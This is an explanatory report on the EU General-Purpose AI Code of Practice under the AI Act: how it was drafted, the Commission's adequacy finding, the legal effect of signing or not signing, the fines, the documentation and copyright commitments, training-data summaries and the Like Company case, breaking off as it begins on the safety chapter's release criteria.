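One argument was that the Code should build on the safety frameworks companies already had, to make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. A code modelled on those documents would have the same gaps.

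Another argument was that harm to rights arises in finished products, so the companies that make those products should deal with it. The signatories answered that the way a developer trains and adjusts a model also affects these risks, and that the Act places duties on both developers and product makers. They also said that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected, and that companies building on the model might receive no information about the rest.

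The last argument was the chairs' reading of the definition, which the signatories rejected for much the same reasons as the lawmakers.

The Act's wording partly supports both sides. The lawmakers' letter is weak evidence of what the law means, because courts rely mainly on the text, its context and its purpose, and give little weight to a negotiator's later account of a closed meeting. But recital 110, which is part of the Act, supports the critics by mentioning harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models could pose. Against them, the definition of systemic risk includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which would have almost no effect under their reading once a model has been classified.

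The chairs' position is stronger for some risks than for others. Small image generators, far behind the most advanced models, can produce abusive images, so it is hard to call that risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination is a closer case. Recruitment software could discriminate long before large models existed, but the second draft described one biased model passing illegal patterns of discrimination on to many products at once. That fits the part of the definition about risks that spread at scale across the value chain. The chairs never explained publicly why they found this persuasive in December but not in March.

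### Lobbying by companies and the US government

Benifei told Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. The timing makes this plausible. In a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation, and that spring the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code. The chairs were also under pressure to win signatures, and the civil society groups feared that they were minimising the Code to gain "maximum sign up".

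None of this proves that American pressure moved discrimination off the list. The US letter became public only after the third draft, the chairs gave a legal reason that would be sufficient by itself, and the AI Office had raised doubts about the list before the new US administration took office. The chairs cannot freely describe their discussions until 2030, so the question may remain unresolved for some time.

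Companies mostly complained about the total burden. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, some large technology companies and their representatives said that the final text still contained measures beyond the scope of the AI Act, while others welcomed the changes. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier ones, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe. Rightsholders objected separately to the copyright chapter.

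The final Code kept the four compulsory risks from the third draft. Signatories must follow a set procedure to decide whether any other risk, including one to fundamental rights, is systemic for their model. This fell short of what the lawmakers had asked for in March, but Benifei accepted it. He and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on the AI Act, welcomed the finished text as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025). Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

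### The adequacy assessment

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the final text on 10 July 2025. Companies could not yet use it to show compliance, because the Commission and the member states still had to endorse it. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply. It found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Board reached the same result in a separate assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

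MediaLaws describes what the Commission examined. It went through the Code chapter by chapter and compared each one with the duty behind it:

- For transparency, it looked at whether the standard form for documenting a model would give regulators and downstream providers accurate and current information.
- For copyright, it looked at the required policy, including the exclusion of known piracy sites and respect for rightholders' opt-outs. It stressed that following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law.
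- For safety and security, it checked that the Code covers the assessment and reduction of risks before and after release, evaluation, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

The Commission then assessed the Code against the requirements that Article 56 sets for any code, and found its objectives clear. It accepted the lack of performance indicators for the time being because the rules were new and signatories differed in their capacities, but encouraged the participants to develop some later. It also concluded that the Code took due account of affected people across the EU, partly because companies have to consider how their models will affect users of other firms' products, including vulnerable people.

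MediaLaws objects that the Commission's opinion passes over the complaints about how the Code was written. The Commission had little legal need to answer them, since Article 56 required it to assess whether the Code covered the duties and served its objectives, and sets few rules for drafting. A better reason to treat the opinion with caution is that the Commission's own AI Office had organised the process, chosen the chairs and advised them on the law. The Commission also judged the Code only the day before the duties applied. If it had rejected the Code, companies would have had no agreed way to comply, and the Commission would have needed months to write its own common rules.

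The Commission can reassess the Code and change the opinion. It expects the AI Office to coordinate an update at least every two years, or sooner if new risks, technical developments or enforcement experience make one necessary.

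## What does a company gain by signing, and what follows if it does not?

A company that signs the Code gains an accepted way to show that it meets its existing duties. The Commission has also promised to supervise signatories mainly by checking that they keep their commitments. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must persuade the AI Office that its own measures fulfil them. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the law, whether or not they have signed, but not for declining to sign.

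### From signature to proof of compliance

The legal effect of signing comes from two paragraphs of the AI Act. Article 53(4) deals with the duties of all providers, and Article 55(2) deals in almost the same words with the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Omnibus changed neither, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under both paragraphs, a provider has these options:

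- rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, "until a harmonised standard is published";
- comply with a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity for the duties that the standard covers;
- "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, signs a form and sends it to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes this step as signalling an "intent to adhere". The signature alone proves little about compliance, because the company still has to carry out the measures, and its evidence is the record of doing so.

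Companies can rely only on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and it has found this one adequate. Both paragraphs still refer to an "approved" code, although the Omnibus deleted the only procedure in Article 56 that used the word. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in a recital that the adequacy assessment is enough, but they cited Article 54(2), on representatives in the EU, when they evidently meant Article 55(2).

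The drafters acknowledged in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website). The Commission assessed the Code's text, not any company's use of it, so the AI Office can still ask whether a signatory did the work properly. Many of the measures leave choices to the company, and the two sides may disagree about whether, for example, a signatory evaluated its model well enough to keep its commitment. But the Commission would find it much harder to justify a case against a signatory that had plainly done everything in the Code, because it would have to explain why it had found the Code adequate.

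### Why a harmonised standard would give more

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission says this puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity, and that the benefit is unique to these standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) likewise says that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence but the company must still meet its legal obligations.

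If the AI Office doubts that a company tested its model properly, a company that followed the Code can point to an accepted method, but it still has to satisfy the office that its tests were adequate. If the company had instead followed a harmonised standard on testing, the office would have to show that the tests did not meet the legal requirements.

| Route | What the company shows | Who carries the burden? | Open to providers of general-purpose models? |
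|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it followed the standard | The authority, which must disprove conformity | No, because no standard exists |
| Signed Code | That it carried out the commitments | The company, with a method the Commission has accepted | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Other adequate means | That its own measures fulfil the duties | The company, which must also justify its method | Yes |

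A standard takes years to reach this status. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to draft the text, and their national members vote on it. The Commission then checks the result against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Under recital 117, the AI Office must also first assess a standard for general-purpose models as suitable (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*).

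The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems. Even this work is late, and in October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish it by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The Commission will review the standards after that.

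Providers of general-purpose models will wait longer for standards. Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (SpringLex, 2024), so it can delay them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission was delaying these standards to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. He added that technical advances and changes to the law could make the standards less relevant by the time they arrive.

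If that date holds, the Code, which lawmakers meant as a stopgap, will have been in use for about five years. Providers could then no longer rely on it, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow this only until a standard is published. A signatory that preferred the Code could presumably present the same measures as "alternative adequate means", but the Act leaves this open.

### What the Commission promises signatories

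The Act has no rules on how the AI Office should treat signatories from day to day. The Commission set out its approach in guidelines and a Q&A. These are policy statements, so a signatory probably could not go to court merely because the office asked it more questions than it expected.

According to the European Commission (2025), enforcement against signatories will focus on monitoring their adherence to the Code. Signatories also benefit from "increased trust" because the AI Office already knows which measures they have taken. On its main page about the Code, the Commission promises them a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The comparison is fair on legal certainty, but a harmonised standard would give signatories more.

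The Commission also initially promised signatories leniency, then weakened the promise. Under the original wording, quoted in Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), for a year the AI Office would not consider signatories that were still implementing the Code to have broken their commitments, and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". Under the Commission's revised answer, the office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, and the words about violating the Act are gone. The original came close to an amnesty from duties that already applied, which was hard to reconcile with the law.

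The only remaining benefit of signing is the Commission's promise to assume good faith. The Commission made this promise because the Code was new and some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time. Those reasons were much weaker by August 2026, when fines became possible.

The Commission lets companies sign only part of the Code, but a company loses the Code's benefits for any chapter it leaves out. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. When Gil Gasiola wrote, it was unclear whether the Commission would allow this, because Article 56 expressly provides for partial adherence only where a provider's models pose no systemic risk. He thought that requiring companies to sign the whole Code would prevent fragmentation, but would conflict with its voluntary nature and might deter them from signing.

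A company with no systemic-risk models, and no plans to develop one, may still sign the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover.

Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. If the AI Office updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a signature from 2025 does not commit a company to later changes. A company that withdraws is no longer bound by the commitments but still has its legal duties, and it would have to prove compliance in the same way as one that never signed.

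### What the Commission expects of other providers

A provider that does not sign must report to the AI Office on the measures it has taken, and should explain how they fulfil its duties. The European Commission expects these reports along with notifications of systemic-risk models and reports of serious incidents. It suggests that the provider do a gap analysis, which compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences.

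For example, a provider that has not signed might protect its model with a security system that differs from the one described in the Code. In a gap analysis, it would list the Code's security measures, show which ones its system matches, and explain why the rest of its system gives enough protection. It can also argue that a measure in the Code goes further than the Act. A signatory has given up much of that freedom by promising to carry out the measure.

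Providers outside the Code can also expect closer supervision. Skadden (2025), a law firm, quotes guidelines in which the Commission predicts "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access". Access means that the AI Office examines the model itself to evaluate it. The requests may come at any point in the model's life and cover later modifications. The Commission explains that the office "will have less of an understanding" of how these providers comply.

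Article 53(4) of the Act requires providers outside the Code to demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance, whereas the gap analysis is a suggestion and the extra requests are a forecast. A provider could present its case in another form, but ignoring the Code altogether would be unwise, since the office's staff know it well and would probably make the comparison themselves.

Refusing to sign is also a poor way to protect trade secrets, because the office may request more documents from a non-signatory than from a signatory. The Act's confidentiality rules do, however, protect whatever it obtains from either.

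### The Commission's reserve powers

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which the Commission had never used. Freshfields explained in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) that following a code with that status would be a way to demonstrate compliance but would still not bring a presumption of conformity. On a stricter reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign.

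The Commission can still write common rules under Article 56(9) if the AI Office assesses the code and finds it inadequate. The article also allowed common rules if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, but the code was finalised in time. Because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, the same institution would assess the code and write the rules.

The Commission could probably still use this power if it changed its mind about the Code, though this is debatable. Article 56(9) applies the deadline only to the first situation, which suggests that a finding of inadequacy could trigger common rules at any time. Recital 117 applies the date on which the Act becomes applicable to both situations, so a company could argue that the power has lapsed. But the wording of an article normally prevails over a recital.

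Common rules would apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, so companies outside the Code would lose the main advantage of not signing, the freedom to choose other methods. This is unlikely for now, because the Commission would first have to withdraw its favourable opinion.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The 3% figure is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

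| Global annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |

The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to size, for the smallest providers. The Omnibus capped fines for small mid-cap companies at the lower of the two figures, but only for fines under Article 99. Fines on providers of general-purpose models come under Article 101, so the rule does not help them.

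The fine may be far below the maximum. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments a provider has made in a code of practice, and Skadden notes that the guidelines also treat adherence as a relevant factor. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. The Commission has not said how much signing might reduce a fine.

Signing may matter less if a company breaks its commitments. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code as such, because the Code is not law. If a commitment goes beyond the Act, a signatory that breaks it has not infringed the Act, though it has weakened its claim to increased trust. If the commitment corresponds to a legal duty, breaking it is likely to be useful evidence that the company breached that duty.

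### Two companies compared

Suppose two companies, Larch and Rowan, each release a model with systemic risk in January 2027. Larch has a turnover of €10 billion and has signed the whole Code. Rowan has a turnover of €200 million and has not signed.

Larch and Rowan must both notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks and secure their systems. Larch prepares the documents described in the Code, and the AI Office checks them against the Code's commitments. Rowan already has its own system for managing risk. It sends the office a report on that system and a gap analysis, which shows that most of its measures match those in the Code and explains those that don't. The office asks Rowan for its test records and access to the model, but asks Larch only a few follow-up questions.

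In March, each company discovers a serious incident. The Act requires them to report it "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm, as Freshfields explains. In this example, the deadline is five days.

If both companies report on the fourth day, Larch can show that it met an agreed deadline. Rowan, which never signed, can cite the same deadline as a sign of what is reasonable. A non-signatory can copy any part of the Code it likes and may gain much of the Code's practical value, but not the promise of lighter supervision.

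If both report on the ninth day, Larch is in some ways worse off, because it has broken a specific commitment and the office can see this at once. Rowan never promised to report within five days and can argue that nine days was not an undue delay in the circumstances. The office may well reject that argument, since it has already accepted the Code's deadlines as a fair reading of the law.

If the Commission found that both companies had broken the Act, it could fine Larch up to €300 million and Rowan up to €15 million, though Rowan's maximum would be a larger share of its turnover. Larch could ask the Commission to take account of the commitments it had kept under the Code, while Rowan would have none to cite.

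### Is the Code voluntary only in name?

Some lawyers doubt that companies have a real choice. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the Code as closer to a baseline for proving compliance than to a voluntary framework. The firm also warned of a two-tier system, in which signatories would be protected from scrutiny for a year even if they did not comply, while other companies would face legal risk immediately.

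The complaint about the first year is overstated. The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so signing protected companies much less than it seemed to. The year ended in August 2026, not August 2025 as the firm stated. A company outside the Code faced a greater risk from a breach that was still going on when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and a signatory in the same position could not count on being excused.

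The point about the baseline is harder to dismiss. By suggesting a gap analysis, the Commission encourages companies that rejected the Code to compare their practices with it. A non-signatory has to spend money explaining why it departs from measures that unelected experts wrote. For a small company with few lawyers, signing may be cheaper.

The Commission replies that the duties come from the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* gives the official position that the Code guides providers "without creating new [obligations], extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, when the guidelines came out, a Commission spokesperson also presented adherence as voluntary and pointed to increased trust as the benefit. On this view, the extra questions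 to non-signatories are a practical result of the Commission knowing less about them.

Signing the Code is legally voluntary. A company can refuse, sign in part, or leave, and the Commission cannot penalise it for doing so. Without a Code, companies would still have the same short, vague duties but less idea of how to meet them. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but companies are usually under more pressure to follow them because they bring a presumption of conformity.

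But the reply does not address the practical complaint. Companies have a real choice if the AI Office accepts well-argued alternatives, including some that omit measures it considers useful. If it treats every difference from the Code as a defect, they will have to follow the Code whether they sign or not. Meta refused to sign, and its case is the office's most prominent opportunity to show which approach it takes.

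## What do signatories promise about documentation and copyright?

Signatories of the Transparency chapter promise to keep a detailed record of each model and to share parts of it with regulators and with companies that build on the model. Signatories of the Copyright chapter promise to follow a written policy on how they collect and use copyrighted works. Both chapters cover every general-purpose model, and every signatory except xAI has accepted them. The Act also requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content. This summary is not part of the Code, but rightsholders such as authors, publishers and musicians depend on it to find out whether a company has used their work.

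### The Transparency chapter

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the drafting of the documentation chapter in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). By the day a model goes on the EU market, a signatory must have recorded everything listed in the chapter's Model Documentation Form, using either the form or its own layout. It must update the record when the model changes, protect it from unintended alterations, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

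Signatories give downstream providers their share of this information without being asked. Downstream providers can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, or to meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a company building a recruitment tool might ask how well the model handles applications written in Slovenian. The signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, but may protect its trade secrets.

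The AI Office receives documentation only on request. It must specify the items it wants, give the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the office. These limits protect confidential information, but they also mean that careless or incomplete records may go unnoticed until the office has a reason to request them.

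The chapter does not apply to open-source models that qualify for the Act's exemption, unless they have systemic risk. A company that builds on an exempt model is not promised an answer within 14 days and must rely on what the developer has published.

### What a regulator could learn from the form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes beside each field to show who may receive the answer. Only the AI Office receives the most sensitive numbers in full; others receive rounded figures or none.

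| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Compute used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
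| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a provider reports a language model with 2.0 × 10^11 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 tokens of training data and 9.0 × 10^24 operations of training compute. The reported compute is just under the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. A common rule of thumb for such a model is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 2.0 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25, twice what the provider reported and well over the threshold.

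There could be an innocent explanation, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But the AI Office would know what to ask, and the form also requires the provider to explain how it measured the compute. A national authority would see only the order of magnitude, which is too coarse to show whether the model is above the threshold.

The fields on data are different because providers answer them mostly by ticking boxes and writing short descriptions. A provider that ticks "private non-publicly available datasets obtained from third parties" must also describe how it obtained the rights to them, unless its public summary already explains this. The office could compare that description with the summary and with any licences the provider claims to hold. The recommended length is at most a few hundred words for each description, and just 20 for the architecture,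 so the completed form gives only an outline of the model.

Signatories need only consider publishing any of this. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the chapter for this and calls for public reporting. Early evidence suggests that signing has not made companies more open with the public. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. Signatories scored higher on documenting use and deployment, but lower on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on compute and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). The scores partly reflect the larger share of open-weight models among the non-signatories, and they cannot show whether signatories keep the private records they promised.

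### The text-and-data-mining exception

Training a model involves copying large amounts of text, images or other material, and under EU law copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's consent. A 2019 copyright directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790) created an exception for text and data mining. Under Article 4, anyone, including a company, may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine them. According to Open Future (2026), a digital policy organisation, this reservation, or "opt-out", has to take an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one for content publicly available online.

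If a newspaper puts its articles online for free and doesn't opt out, AI developers can copy them without permission or payment under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. If it validly opts out, they need its permission. If it puts the articles behind a paywall, a developer that bypasses the paywall has no lawful access and cannot rely on the exception, whether or not the newspaper opted out.

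The exception leaves it to rightsholders to opt out, but an opt-out has little effect if crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, cannot detect it or do not obey it. Most of the Copyright chapter therefore concerns how signatories identify and respect opt-outs.

### The five measures of the Copyright chapter

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the two lawyers who led on copyright, divided the chapter into five measures. They appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025):

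- Draw up a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, and make particular people or teams responsible for it. Publishing a summary of it is optional.
- Crawl only content that is lawfully accessible. Crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and must avoid websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
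- Identify and obey machine-readable opt-outs, and publish information about the crawlers and how they do this.
- Limit infringing outputs, with technical safeguards that stop a model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and with terms of use that prohibit infringing uses. For open-source models, a warning to users in the documentation replaces the ban in the terms.
- Name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints about breaches of the chapter. Signatories must handle these diligently and within a reasonable time, but may dismiss those that are manifestly unfounded or repeat an earlier one.

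Small companies can take measures in proportion to their size. A signatory that carries out all five measures can still infringe copyright, and a rightsholder can still sue it.

The third measure caused the most argument. Signatories must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Nearly every crawler can read such a file, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that relying on it has been controversial because it was not designed for reserving rights. The file applies to a web address rather than to a work, so a photographer can block crawlers from her own website but not from a magazine's site that shows the same pictures.

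The chapter therefore covers other machine-readable signals, such as metadata embedded in an image. The third draft would only have required signatories to make "best efforts" to respect these, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office publishes third draft* (2025). The final text requires signatories to identify and comply with them, but it covers fewer signals. A European or international standards body must have adopted the protocol, or the protocol must be widely used and have gained general agreement in an EU-level process.

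That process was slow to start. The Commission consulted on possible protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The Commission was still working towards agreement when it replied to a March 2026 resolution in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It was also finishing a study of a central registry of opt-outs that would recognise works by digital fingerprint. Such a registry could help the photographer by identifying her pictures wherever they appeared.

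The second and third measures apply only when a signatory crawls the web or has someone crawl on its behalf. A signatory that downloads a ready-made dataset makes no specific promise to check whether the dataset's compiler respected paywalls and opt-outs, although copyright law still applies to its use of that data. This gap matters in practice because many developers use Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

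### The public summary of training content

The Commission published the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code and nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, from pre-training to final fine-tuning. The summary need not cover material that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

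The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, the provider names each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
- For licensed data, it states only that licences exist and what type of content they cover.
- For other private datasets, it lists the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them.
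- For data it crawled itself, it gives the names and behaviour of its crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data and AI-generated data, it states whether it used them, which of its services the user data came from, and which models generated the synthetic data.

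The provider must also explain how it respected opt-outs and state whether it has signed the Code. It must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market. If it trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Providers do not have to publish exact amounts of training data. For text, they tick one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. The Commission reasons that the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and that a company's exact mix of data is a trade secret. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly, not whether it used a particular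 work.

### How fully providers have published summaries

In the first months, the largest developers published nothing that met the template. The Danish Rights Alliance's *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5 without a summary after the duty began. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's training data in its model card, but according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the description fell short of even the template's modest requirements.

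*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The search did find four from smaller organisations, and a document from Microsoft about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template. The paper grades these five on 242 points, such as whether a field contained an answer and whether a reader could understand it. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, partly because Microsoft answered a question about its data sources by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

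A provider could score highly by filling in the template well, even if it disclosed little. Bria AI, for example, scored well but had little to disclose because it had trained its model only on licensed data.

By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had reported 39 summaries, including some from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and estimated that 20 models still lacked one. The lab, where two of the January study's authors work, mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

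The lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a C does not by itself mean that a provider broke the law. More seriously, it found that no provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires this of any provider that trained on scraped content. Most said they had used Common Crawl without naming the version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were in it. Some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Later that month the Commission sent its first information requests, on safety and transparency, to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

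### Rightsholders' objections

Rightsholders had opposed the drafts from early on. In March 2025, according to Fortune, major copyright holders said the third draft "sets the bar so low" that it would not help authors and performers enforce their rights against crawlers. They also objected to the template. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies, and the Danish Rights Alliance argued that the template gives too little information to enforce copyright.

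The summary is a weak tool for proving infringement. A small publisher's website may fall outside the top tenth of domains, and a provider need not name a minor dataset that contains the publisher's work. The Commission can fairly reply that the Act provides only for a "summary", and that rightsholders can still use ordinary court procedures to obtain evidence. But that does not excuse providers that leave out the domain list altogether.

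The European Parliament sided with rightsholders in its resolution of 10 March 2026, in which it called the existing rules insufficient and asked for more transparency, easier licensing and fair payment. The Commission promised to examine the exception for text and data mining as part of a review of the 2019 directive, and to explore new ways for rightsholders to get information and negotiate licences. Neither the resolution nor the Commission's promises changed providers' duties.

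### Developers' objections

Some developers complain that the Copyright chapter goes too far. When Google signed the Code, it listed departures from EU copyright law among its concerns. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, had called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright". It supported the measures on infringing outputs and lawful access but criticised the requirement to respect machine-readable opt-out protocols.

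That criticism mostly fails because Article 53 of the Act requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", which would be hard to read as covering robots.txt alone. Developers have a better case against the complaints procedure, which Article 53 does not mention, though a provider that objects to it need not sign the code.

Copyright law is national, so a company that trains a model in California may owe EU rightsholders nothing under US law for copies it made there. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, providers should nonetheless have a policy that respects EU opt-outs wherever they trained the model, so that they cannot gain an advantage by training abroad. Signatories may therefore promise more than copyright law requires, but the extra burden comes from the Act rather than the Code.

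### The Like Company case

The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the exception for text and data mining covers AI training. Its first case on generative AI began in Hungary, where Like Company, which runs several news websites, sued Google. The company claimed that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and had repeatedly reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

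In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles for it. He still thought that the exception generally permits training. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he said this applies only if access to the work is lawful and there is no valid opt-out. He also accepted that some cases might fail the "three-step test", which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

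Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles in real time to answer questions. The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* explains that a provider may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot bypasses a paywall, or if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Reporting only the facts is allowed.

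The opinion is not binding, but the Court follows most such opinions and will rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). National courts are also deciding such cases. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought over song lyrics.

If the Court agrees with Szpunar on training, it will confirm the legal basis of the Copyright chapter. Rightsholders who object to training will then depend even more on opt-outs, so the form of the opt-out will matter greatly. *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (European Publishers Council, 2026) interprets the opinion as supporting opt-outs written in ordinary language in a website's terms. Signatories have promised to obey only machine-readable protocols, so on that reading a company could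 keep its promise and still copy articles unlawfully.

The publishers also responded to the missing evidence by arguing that they cannot prove a use that companies do not disclose. Like Company's claim concerns a period before any provider had to publish a summary. Even a complete summary might not have helped, since Like Company's websites might have fallen outside the top 10% of domains.

The opinion also shows a gap in both the chapter and the summary. The chapter's technical safeguards concern the reproduction of training content, and the compulsory parts of the summary do not cover material that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The chapter and the summary therefore help news publishers least with the practice that Szpunar considered most likely to infringe their rights.

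## How must a signatory decide whether a model is safe enough to release?

A signatory of the Safety and Security chapter may release a model only after finding that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria in a standing policy, the Safety and Security Framework. For each model, the company identifies the risks, tests for them, estimates their probability and severity, and compares the results with its criteria. The company sends its criteria and reasoning to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval to release the model.

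Commitments 1 to 4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published as part of the Code, describe how a signatory must decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They apply only to models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the chapter, the chairs say they drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

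### What the Framework contains

A company's Framework covers all its models with systemic risk. Besides a general description of how the company assesses and reduces risk, it must contain:

- the trigger points at which the company will run quick tests on a model, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new group of users, with reasons for choosing them;
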